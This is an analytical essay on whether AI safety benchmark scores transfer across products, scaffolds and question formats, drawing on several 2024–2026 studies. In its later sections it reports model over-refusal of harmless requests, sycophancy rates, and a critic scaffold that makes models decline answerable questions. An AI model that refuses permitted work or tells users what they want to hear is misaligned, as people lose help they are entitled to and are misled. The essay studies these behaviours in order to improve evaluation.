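Portability was one of the participants' five criteria, along with validity, simplicity, predictive performance and the resources a measure needs. Making a measure more portable sometimes made it less valid. For example, a data scientist in veterinary medicine used coarse health information so that a model would work in different clinics. The makers of a general safety benchmark face a similar choice, since a rule that works for every product will tend to miss what matters in only one.

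The same data scientist worked with vets on written rules for which animals had a disease. They revised the rules 20 to 30 times, after reading clinical notes and finding animals that the rules had misclassified. He stopped when the definition covered the main features of the disease, and accepted that about 10% of cases would be wrong. The vets could not have dictated the final rules at the start, which supports the claim about practical knowledge. But they ended up with written rules that someone else could apply, and what they still couldn't express was left in the remaining errors. On this evidence, the need for practical knowledge delays a good benchmark more than it prevents one.

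Bricolage also gives people room to lower their standards. Guerdan and colleagues call this standard erosion, and saw signs of it in several projects where participants accepted weaker validity in exchange for better predictions or a simpler model. One participant would not proceed with a score below 0.7 on a common measure of predictive performance, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Validity had no such minimum and was easier to compromise on. The researchers suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they begin. They oppose making teams fix the whole problem definition before training a model, because that would prevent the learning they observed. A product team under pressure to release could also set minimums for safety before it begins.

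Familiarity with a setting is not always enough either. One participant was building a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease when he realised that his data covered only people who already looked ill to their doctors, whereas the model would have been used on everyone who came into the clinic. The flaw did not show in the model's accuracy figures, which were good. He found no way around it and abandoned the project. He learned only later of case-control methods, a standard approach in biostatistics that suited his problem.

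The study is small, its participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and most of its evidence is people's memories of their own projects. None of the projects was a safety evaluation of a language model. Li and colleagues have proposed using bricolage for such evaluations, but there still needs to be separate evidence for that proposal.

### Harms that look the same everywhere

This argument doesn't hold for help with weapons that could kill thousands, such as the nerve gas mentioned earlier, because such help is dangerous in almost any product.

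Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, but not bioweapons. They argue that information about pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most questions at those stages concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping. Part of this argument depends on what models could do in early 2024. A model that can guide a beginner through laboratory work is more dangerous than one that repeats what is on the internet, whatever product it is used in. The point about ordinary-looking questions holds up better, and it is a problem for benchmarks whose prompts mostly request harmful content directly.

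The inequality from the phishing example helps explain why these harms seem independent of context. For a direct request for a mass-casualty weapon, H is so large that refusal is right in almost any product, even if p is tiny. Context could still change the answer to a borderline question from a vetted vaccine laboratory, where p is lower and B much higher. B also matters for sexual images of adults. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual images as an exception, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nudity, because users would lose less than if developers blocked all emails.

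Cullen's short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), objects to blanket statements on either side and argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the place of deployment. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for nerve gas, a general benchmark is a sensible way to check the training. This objection succeeds for a limited class of harms, so premise 1 should be qualified with "for most harms". Even for these harms, a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because someone could still ask for dangerous help in innocent-looking pieces.

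### Which differences matter

A more general complaint is that "everything depends on context" is no help to an evaluator. No two deployments are identical, and most differences are trivial. Selbst and colleagues invite the complaint when they write that intended outcomes "will always be disrupted" once software moves to a new context. Taken literally, this would also rule out local evaluation, because every evaluation applies results from the cases people have examined to cases they haven't. A hospital that tests an assistant in March wants to rely on the result in April, with new patients and perhaps new nurses.

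Selbst and colleagues' practical advice is more moderate. They admit that nobody can design for every social circumstance, and recommend including at least one technical and one social element in any analysis and being clear about which ones. For the mental-health chatbot, that might mean testing the model together with the staff who answer the crisis line. This is a useful minimum, but the company still has to decide which social element to include.

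The inequality gives a partial answer. A difference between two products matters if it changes p, H or B enough to reverse the decision. A new logo wouldn't change any of them, but opening a staff tool to anonymous users could raise p. Giving patients an assistant designed for doctors could raise H, because patients are less likely to notice a wrong dose. Evaluators would have to estimate these quantities, often roughly, and agree on what counts as harm before estimating H.

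Guerdan and colleagues suggest a more concrete aid for data scientists who want to reuse a measure from another project. A team would compare the original project's goals, available data and reasons for choosing the target with its own. They found many guidelines for documenting datasets and models, but none for judging whether a definition of the problem would transfer to a new project.

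## The case for carrying a score over only when its assumptions hold

A score from one product can still be evidence about another if the team can say which differences between them matter. People who take the intermediate view treat "this result also holds in our product" as a claim that rests on assumptions. The team writes the assumptions down, argues about them and checks the ones it can. The score carries over if they hold, sometimes after a correction; otherwise the team needs new evidence.

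Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe in *External Validity* that the literature on generalising from experiments mostly lists "threats", ways a result could fail elsewhere, and rarely states the conditions under which it would hold. They explain that listing threats makes an author look careful, whereas stating an assumption gives critics something to attack, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A warning that benchmark results may not generalise is one such threat. It is usually true, but a bank can't use it to decide whether a particular score applies to its help desk.

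### From a concept to a number

A score can fail to carry over for several reasons, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a way to tell them apart. They see the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem like those in social science, where researchers also have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as ideology or media bias. They adapt a four-level framework from political science. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The last column of the table adds what might go wrong in a new product.

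| Level | Demeaning text as an example | Possible trouble in a new product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | Any text that might demean any group | Users have a different idea of what demeans them |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition, with things to count | Listed patterns, such as likening a group to animals or a disease, for a few chosen groups | The list leaves out local slurs |
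| Instruments: the people, guidelines and programs that do the counting | Trained annotators mark each pattern | A program that replaces the annotators misreads slang |
| Measurements: the resulting numbers | Total patterns in a set of outputs | The outputs came from a different kind of user |

People who know nothing about classifiers can still argue about the definition, for example by objecting that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a vague concept to an instrument, which hides choices about what to include. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers without telling them precisely what a stereotype was, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counted. The problem with AILuminate's disclaimer rule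 is the definition itself, so training raters better wouldn't fix it.

Wallach and colleagues also list seven kinds of evidence about validity. The simplest is whether a measure looks reasonable to the people it affects. A measure should agree with other validated measures of the same thing and differ from measures of something else, such as mere hostility. It should also fit what people already know. If demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints, products measured as having more of it should attract more complaints. The researchers include the consequences of using the measure as well. For example, a filter built on it might censor people who ask for advice on writing about their own experience of prejudice.

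They want evaluators to re-examine this evidence whenever an instrument is used in a new context. They admit that nobody knows definitively how much validity is enough, and ask only for a higher standard when the stakes are high. Their framework helps a team find the weak point in a transfer, but it doesn't predict how much the score will change.

### How a failure rate changes

Some arithmetic helps with that. Suppose that evaluators sort interactions into types. Let p be the share of all interactions that belong to a type, and f the rate at which the system fails on that type. Then, adding over all types:

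benchmark rate = Σ p_bench × f_bench

deployment rate = Σ p_dep × f_dep

The difference between the two rates splits into two sums:

deployment rate − benchmark rate = Σ (p_dep − p_bench) × f_bench + Σ p_dep × (f_dep − f_bench)

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of interactions. If the benchmark covers every type of interaction and the team knows the new mix, the team can correct for this effect by reweighting the benchmark's results, without testing the model again. The second sum is the effect of different failure rates on the same type of interaction, which a team can measure only in the new setting. The rates can differ because the system behaves differently there or because people there count different replies as failures.

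In an invented example, a company wants a model for its mental-health chatbot and finds a benchmark with 90% single messages and 10% long conversations. The chatbot's interactions are 20% single messages and 80% long conversations.

| | Fails on single messages | Fails on long conversations | Benchmark total | Chatbot total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Model B | 3% | 4% | 3.1% | 3.8% |

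Model A scores better on the benchmark, but in the chatbot it fails more than twice as often as model B. The benchmark's figures are all accurate, but the company would be using an average over the wrong mix. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) similarly argues that what matters when deploying agents is whether a ranking transfers. It cites rank correlations between agent benchmarks as low as 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order.

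The example so far assumes that each model's failure rates stay the same. Now suppose that model A fails on 15% of long conversations in the real system, perhaps because the chatbot is instructed to be warm and becomes too agreeable. Its overall failure rate is then 12.2%, which is 10.3 percentage points above its benchmark score. The change of mix accounts for 6.3 points and the higher failure rate on long conversations for the other 4. Reweighting would have let the company predict the 6.3 points but not the other 4.

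This split depends on the order of the calculation. If the company changed the failure rate first and the mix second, it would attribute only 0.5 points to the failure rate and 9.8 to the mix, because long conversations are rare in the benchmark. The total is the same either way. Changing the mix first is more practical because a team can often estimate the new mix before testing anything in the new setting.

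A benchmark may also lack a type entirely. AILuminate's version 1.0 has no long conversations, so reweighting it cannot produce a figure for them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) handles this problem with a third term. The paper studies prediction models, including one trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. That model is right 70% of the time in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland.

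To compare the states fairly, they train a second model to guess which state a person comes from. The people it can't place confidently are common to both states, and the researchers compare error rates on them. The drop in accuracy then has three possible sources, each with its own remedy:

- Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict in West Virginia. The modeller can reweight the West Virginia data and refit the model.
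- Similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states. The modeller needs new data from Maryland, or additional facts about each person that explain the difference.
- Maryland has people of a kind that West Virginia rarely or never has. A survey could target those people.

Cai and colleagues need some labelled cases from Maryland before they can apply their method, so it is better suited to diagnosing a failed transfer than to predicting one. The method also shows that "test it locally" is incomplete advice, because a team that knows why performance dropped can collect much less data.

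### When reweighting is justified

Reweighting assumes that failure rates stay the same within each type. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the evaluators chose the types, and Pearl and Bareinboim's work on "transportability" is mostly about this choice. They define transportability as a licence to apply an effect found in experiments on one population to another population that researchers can only observe.

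Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average them using New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and "do" means that the experimenters set the treatment instead of letting people choose it. For a benchmark, x would be the use of a particular model, y an unsafe reply and z the type of interaction. The formula is then the same reweighting that took model A from 1.9% to 8.2%.

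Pearl and Bareinboim next replace age with skill in the local language. Skill has no effect on the treatment's success, but it is correlated with age, which nobody recorded. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted result is wrong. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why language skill differs between the cities.

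Evaluators could make the same mistake with conversation length. Conversations with the mental-health chatbot may be long because users reveal their distress gradually, and model A may handle that gradual disclosure badly. Conversations in a tutoring app may be long because there are twenty exercises. If so, a team that applied the 10% failure rate to the tutoring app would be reweighting by length when gradual disclosure caused the failures. Hazard categories could mislead evaluators in the same way if, for example, indirect wording caused more failures than the topic did.

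Pearl and Bareinboim put such knowledge into a "selection diagram". Researchers draw arrows from causes to effects, then add a marker wherever a mechanism might differ between the two populations. Where they leave out a marker, they assume the mechanism is the same. An effect is transportable if the diagram, the experiments and the observations from both populations always determine a single value for it. The strictest version of the local view amounts to marking every variable. Researchers then learn nothing about the new population from the experiment and have to work out the effect from observations made there.

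This makes disagreements about context more precise, but it also partly supports the local view, because somebody has to know both settings well enough to place the markers. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing a diagram of one population. Their proofs show what follows from a diagram but can't establish that the diagram is right.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes how a correction for an automated judge's errors can stop working for a new model, even if the prompts are identical. The new model may write longer replies, or replies in a style that the judge scores more highly, so the same score no longer means the same thing. The proposed check is to have people label some of the new model's replies and see whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, evaluators should redo the correction or stop making claims about absolute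 rates.

### A card of stated assumptions

Most teams won't draw causal diagrams. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler document called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's makers record how they built it in one half of the card. Anyone who wants to use the results then notes in the other half which assumptions hold in their own setting.

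The card distinguishes two kinds of assumption. A task assumption is about the conversations, for example that test messages resemble those of real users. Evaluators can check it by collecting real conversations, and can often fix a failure by improving the benchmark. An outcome assumption is about what happens beyond the conversation, for example that a user in crisis calls the number a chatbot gives her. No set of prompts can establish this, so evaluators need a study of users' behaviour or a randomised trial.

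One of the cards compares medical licensing exams with work in a hospital. In shortened form:

| Question | Kind | Licensing exams | Does the assumption hold in the hospital? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Licensing boards, mostly clinicians and teachers | Partly, since exam questions differ from real cases |
| Does each example contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | No, clinicians gather it as they go |
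| Is there one exchange or several? | Task | One | No, there are several |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, physicians decide |
| What does the test measure? | Outcome | Correct exam answers | No, the aim is to diagnose actual patients and interpret their tests |

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have one of four conditions, such as appendicitis. In one version of the test, a model received all the relevant results at once. In the other, it received only the history of the patient's illness and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to make a diagnosis.

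The three models that took both versions did worse when they had to gather the information themselves. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for OASST, and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM. The models often failed to request tests that medical guidelines recommend. WizardLM requested a physical examination in only 64% of cases, although the guidelines for all four conditions recommend one.

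This comparison tests the card better than the contrast with exams does. Hager and colleagues took the exam results from other studies, in which language models pass comfortably, so that contrast mixes different questions and sometimes different models. Their own two versions used the same models and the same patients, so the loss of 11 to 13 points comes from having to work step by step without full information, which covers two of the card's task assumptions together. Reweighting the exam questions to match the hospital's mix of diseases could not have revealed this loss, because the failure rate changed for the same patients.

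Other results show that a hospital could fill in the card honestly and still be surprised by how a model performs. Even with all the information, the five models in that comparison scored 16 to 25 points lower on average than four doctors on a sample of 80 patients. The models were also sensitive to details that no question on the card covers. Presenting the same test results in a different order changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, by 10.6 points.

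The study also does not test the card's outcome assumptions. The card describes physicians who make the final decision, but Hager and colleagues had the models work alone on old records. Their accuracy figures are out of date. Data-protection rules kept the researchers from sending the records to commercial services, so they used open models based on Llama 2, and developers have since released far stronger ones. The method of changing one condition at a time while keeping the patients the same is still useful.

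Raman and colleagues suggest doing this for each assumption on a card. They write the gap between benchmark and deployment as an approximate sum, with one term for each assumption that fails:

deployment performance − benchmark performance ≈ Σ Γ_a

Γ_a is the change in performance when evaluators drop assumption a. Its size depends on the order in which they drop the assumptions, as with the chatbot's mix and failure rates, so Raman and colleagues use these terms only to decide what to test first. In one medical trial, they attribute about half the gap to each kind of assumption, but they don't expect those numbers to apply elsewhere.

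Raman and colleagues then recommend testing in stages. A team compares the card with its own product, collects some local conversations and tests the task assumptions. If the losses are small or the team can fix them, it ranks the outcome assumptions and runs behavioural studies or trials on the most important ones. They expect critics to say this costs too much, and reply that the task assumptions need only a few local samples. That is reasonable for large differences like those in the hospital study, but not for rare failures. If a team tests 300 local conversations and finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

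Another objection is that a card only records what practitioners already know. Raman and colleagues answer that a clinic may know that its patients phrase questions differently from doctors without knowing whether this matters more than conversation length. This is a good argument for measuring the terms but a weaker one for the card itself. They say that nobody has validated the cards, so there is no evidence yet that using them improves decisions.

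### Who knows the mix before release?

All of this seems to require knowledge that a team gets only after release. Before then, nobody has seen how people use the product, so p_dep is a guess. Conversations from another product are an imperfect substitute. As Wallach and colleagues point out, what a user types depends on what the system has just said, so the same users would have had different conversations with a new system. Developers can simulate users instead, but they have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

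*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) contains a stronger version of the objection. Writing down a probability distribution for future conversations is no reason to believe they will follow it. Without substantive grounds for connecting their test data to later use, evaluators cannot defend any interpretation of a benchmark average. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) provides some empirical support for this worry, linking natural changes in users' prompts to worse performance after deployment.

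The objection applies to any single predicted failure rate, but a company can make many decisions without one. With the failure rates in the table, model A is better if fewer than 25% of the chatbot's interactions are long conversations, and model B is better if more are. A company that expects long conversations to make up between 50% and 90% of interactions can therefore choose model B without a precise estimate. If it will accept a failure rate of up to 5%, model B meets that limit under any mix, because its rate is always between 3% and 4%, whereas model A meets it only if long conversations make up no more than about 44%. These conclusions still assume that every interaction is one of the two types and that the failure rates hold in the real system. The company would do better to spend its testing budget on checking those assumptions than on forecasting the mix more exactly.

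A developer replacing an existing model has better information. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the new model writes the next reply in a sample of real conversations with an earlier model. In six of nine categories of disallowed content, this predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts did. The researchers also measured the problem that Wallach and colleagues raise by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2 with its replies in conversations begun with GPT-5.4 itself. A separate comparison isolated errors from the test environment, such as tools that did not work as they do in the product.

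This method is much less useful to a hospital about to introduce its first assistant, because it has no earlier conversations to sample and its telephone records may be a poor guide to what patients will type to a machine. The hospital could begin with a small supervised trial to get a first estimate of both the mix and the failure rates.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that evaluators should treat such estimates as hypotheses and correct them after release. They compare this with medicine, where trials before approval come in stages and doctors report side effects afterwards. Reports to an American database helped uncover heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and officials then adjusted their dosage advice for the group most at risk, males aged 12 to 17. Similarly, an AI developer might learn from monitoring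 that users often misunderstand the working code its model writes. It could then add a test of whether the code is easy to read, and the next version's score would be a better guide to real use.

For the mental-health chatbot, the company could record the mix of conversations and the failure rates it expects before release, then compare them with what it sees a month later. If the mix was wrong, reweighting may be enough. If model B fails on 9% of long conversations instead of 4%, the benchmark's figure did not carry over, and the company has to find out why before relying on the benchmark again.

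Such a programme needs money and cooperation. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of Stanford's HELM benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours on high-end processors for open ones. Monitoring real use adds to the expense. They want shared tools, and public institutions that take on part of the work, as the agencies that test drugs and cars do. But more money wouldn't make learning from use suitable for every failure. A company can correct a wrong estimate of how often its chatbot gives clumsy advice, but if the chatbot misses a suicide risk or helps someone with a weapon, the correction may come too late for the people harmed.

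## Whether measured safety holds across tests, systems and users

Controlled experiments can expose some of these problems before anyone is harmed. Researchers keep the model and the questions the same, change one other thing, such as the scaffold or the interface, and measure how much the score changes. In experiments published in 2026, giving a model a simple tool loop or a critic barely changed average safety scores. Changing the answer format, switching on web search or splitting questions into pieces had larger effects, and some of these changes altered how the models ranked. But a score is unlikely to carry over to a product if it doesn't carry over to another test of the same property, so the comparison between tests comes first.

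### Tests that share a label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. Two of the social-science checks that Wallach and colleagues list compare a measure with validated measures, one using measures of the same quality and the other using measures of different qualities. Few safety benchmarks, if any, are validated well enough to be used this way, so Desai and colleagues adapted the checks. They labelled each benchmark with the quality it is meant to measure and compared benchmarks that share a label. The seven safety labels are refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. The 17 non-safety benchmarks measure reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation.

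For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers ranked the models on both and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models come in the same order on two benchmarks, except that the top two change places and so do the bottom two. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and exactly opposite orders give −1. A value near 0 means that the order on one benchmark is no guide to the order on the other.

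Ability benchmarks with the same label mostly gave similar results. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, and the correlations between those for refusal, safety detection or bias were often close to zero or negative. A company choosing the least biased of several models could easily have picked a different one depending on which benchmark it used.

Individual answers showed a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues used a standard formula from educational testing for the chance that a model passes an item:

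P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's level of the quality and b is the item's difficulty. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once with one θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, separate values shouldn't help much. For benchmarks with the same label, separate values improved the predictions by an average of 0.012 for ability and 0.032 for safety, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Both gains are small, so the rankings are the stronger evidence.

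Two well-made benchmarks can disagree because they define the same term differently. One bias test may look for stereotyped guesses and another for unequal treatment of job applicants, and a model might do well on only one of them. Desai and colleagues make the same point, but they don't claim to explain why the safety benchmarks disagree. The reason matters less to a buyer, because a score on one bias test doesn't carry over to another unless both define bias the same way.

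As benchmark designers would expect, models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so refusal and over-refusal benchmarks ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. Two companies that trust the same tests may therefore need different models, for example if one makes a children's app and the other makes a medical reference tool.

Models can also rank differently when two teams run the same benchmark. On ten benchmarks, Desai and colleagues' rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 with those from Stanford's HELM. On four others, where models' free-form answers had to match a key exactly, the average was only 0.25, and the researchers left these four out of their main analysis. The correlation was probably lower because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the researchers' prompts did not, which affected how models formatted their answers.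 Only three models appeared in both datasets, so both averages are rough.

The study is also limited because it covers only single exchanges, relies on automatic scoring, and uses labels the researchers chose themselves. But the main results held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so the results are probably not specific to one generation of models.

### When a safety score follows ability

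An older worry is that safety benchmarks partly measure how capable a model is. Desai and colleagues cite *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, which found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow their general ability. If so, a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Similarly, the 2026 comparison found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with each other.

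BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark in which each question follows a short passage about people from different social groups. Each question comes in two versions. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is that nobody can tell. In the other version, it does. For example, one ambiguous passage mentions only that Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is which of them is strong. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just have misread the passage.

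BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet this score is often the only bias result developers report when they release a commercial model. If a new version scores better on BBQ, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model has become fairer or better at reading.

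This doesn't apply to every safety benchmark. The rankings on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated far more closely with other over-refusal tests than with any kind of ability.

Benchmarks also agreed with one another because of how their makers scored responses. In a regression on refusal, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or an automated judge) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks with an automated judge and the rest, the label no longer predicted agreement. Automated judges may share biases, such as scoring longer replies higher, but the regression doesn't test this.

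Differing definitions may be another reason for the disagreement. Of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues, only 79 take their definitions or measures from an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The makers of the rest had to decide for themselves what "toxic" or "biased" means, and there is no reason to expect them all to agree.

Benchmarks that test only for risks their makers already knew about, using prompts fixed in advance, could agree perfectly about a model and still all miss the same fault. Yu and colleagues count 170 benchmarks of this kind. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, for example by automatically rewriting attack prompts. Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but rarely treat as safety risks, such as distribution shift, and two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

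### Six models in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, examined whether a model's score holds once developers put it inside a scaffold. The paper covers six models that were current in February 2026, which their developers have mostly replaced since. It uses four benchmarks:

- BBQ, for bias
- TruthfulQA, for common misconceptions
- a set of opinion questions for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear
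- a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones

Each model answered up to 2,617 questions in each of four configurations. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The model receives the question and answers it | 75.9% | |
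| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using tools, for up to five rounds | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Critic | The same model, with different instructions, criticises the answer, and may prompt one revision | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each one separately and combines the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 |

(Gringras calculated the changes before rounding.)

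To make the map-reduce result easier to grasp, Gringras borrows a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ 0.073 ≈ 14

Sending these questions through map-reduce instead of directly to the models causes, on average, one extra failure for every 14 questions. About 9.6 of the 14 answers are safe with map-reduce, compared with 10.6 without it. This average depends on the mix of questions. Map-reduce causes one extra failure for every five TruthfulQA questions and one for every twelve BBQ questions, but it raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points.

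That gain is weak evidence of better safety, because three-quarters of the questions in the combined test are harmless, so a model that refuses less often will usually score better. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of the harmless requests when asked directly and 37.1% under map-reduce, a real improvement. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the dangerous requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. A company that read only the combined score could not tell these two kinds of change apart.

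Gringras ran an equivalence test for ReAct and the critic, because a failure to find a difference could mean only that the experiment was too small. He decided in advance to treat effects of less than 2 points in either direction as negligible. Both 90% confidence intervals fall inside that range, at −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic. This is positive evidence that the average effect is small, which supports portability. For either scaffold, the direct score is a good estimate of how often a typical model gives an unsafe answer across these four tests.

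The effects of scaffolds vary more across benchmarks than the equivalence test on the averages suggests, though. When Gringras applied the test to each benchmark separately, only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. Its instructions tell it to look for bias, and models with such instructions tend to answer "cannot be determined" even on these questions. In a product, the assistant would avoid answering straightforward questions about women or immigrants.

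Individual models also differed:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

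Gemini's scores exclude sycophancy because the provider had answered those questions with an older model. Among the other five models, Llama 4 comes last when asked directly. Under map-reduce, it comes second at about 68%, and DeepSeek drops to last at about 55%. The critic hardly changed the average, but with it Llama 4 still overtakes GPT-5.2 by about a point. The average score can therefore carry over to a new scaffold even when the ranking does not, which is a problem for a company that wants the benchmark mainly to choose a model.

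### Multiple choice or open answers

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy questions are all multiple choice, but people rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from. Gringras therefore gave five of the models 220 questions both with and without the list of answers. Some of the questions tested facts about AI or general knowledge (from the MMLU benchmark) rather than safety.

| Questions | With a list of answers | Open answer | Difference in points |
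| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The open form raised scores on the safety questions by about 5 to 20 points. One plausible reason is that a list of answers shows the model a tempting wrong one, such as the opinion that would please the user. On general knowledge questions, the list more likely helps, because recognising the right answer is easier than recalling it.

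Scoring also differed between the two forms. A program read the letter of each multiple-choice answer, while an automated judge graded the open ones, so a lenient judge could account for part of each difference. Gringras had another language model check 30 of the judge's BBQ verdicts, and it found none too lenient, but the sample is small and no person checked it. The differences show how much changing the test procedure moves the score, but they don't establish that models are 20 points less sycophantic in ordinary conversation.

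The question format also changed which model scored best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led on the multiple-choice questions with 57.1%, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 42.1%. On the open questions, GPT-5.2 rose only to 60.0%, while Opus rose to 75.0%. On the open version of BBQ, all five models scored at least 97.5%, which made them harder to tell apart. Much of the difference in bias that BBQ measures between these models therefore seems to depend on giving them a list of answers to choose from.

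One result from this part of the experiment favours portability. Gringras ran every question both directly and through a simpler scaffold, in which three copies of the model each saw the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. With a list of answers, the models got 772 of 1,100 questions right in both arrangements. Without one, they got 843 right directly and 837 through the scaffold. The extra calls barely lowered scores overall as long as each copy of the model saw the full question.

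### What map-reduce takes away

In the main experiment, the map-reduce scaffold gave copies of the model sub-questions rather than the full question. Gringras recorded what the scaffold passed along and found signs of a list of answer options in half of the 150 original questions, but in at most 4% of the sub-questions. The copies were answering open questions, and the final step had to match their answers to a list the copies had not been given.

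Gringras tested this explanation by adding the list to every sub-question for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. The share of the lost points that came back was

recovery = (score with the list restored − map-reduce score) ÷ (direct score − map-reduce score)

Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the list restored, so it recovered 29 of the 32 lost answers, or 91%. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The extra text also told the copies to consider the options, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the list.

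This makes the 7.3-point loss harder to apply to real products. If most of it comes from breaking up multiple-choice questions, a company whose users never ask such questions may not see it. But real requests also contain details that a scaffold can lose. For example, a user might ask for a meal plan and mention that she is recovering from an eating disorder. A scaffold that passes on "write a 1,200-calorie meal plan" as a separate task has removed the fact that made the request dangerous. Gringras did not test such cases, but recommends that auditors check how much safety-critical text reaches each call, which costs little compared with a new benchmark run.

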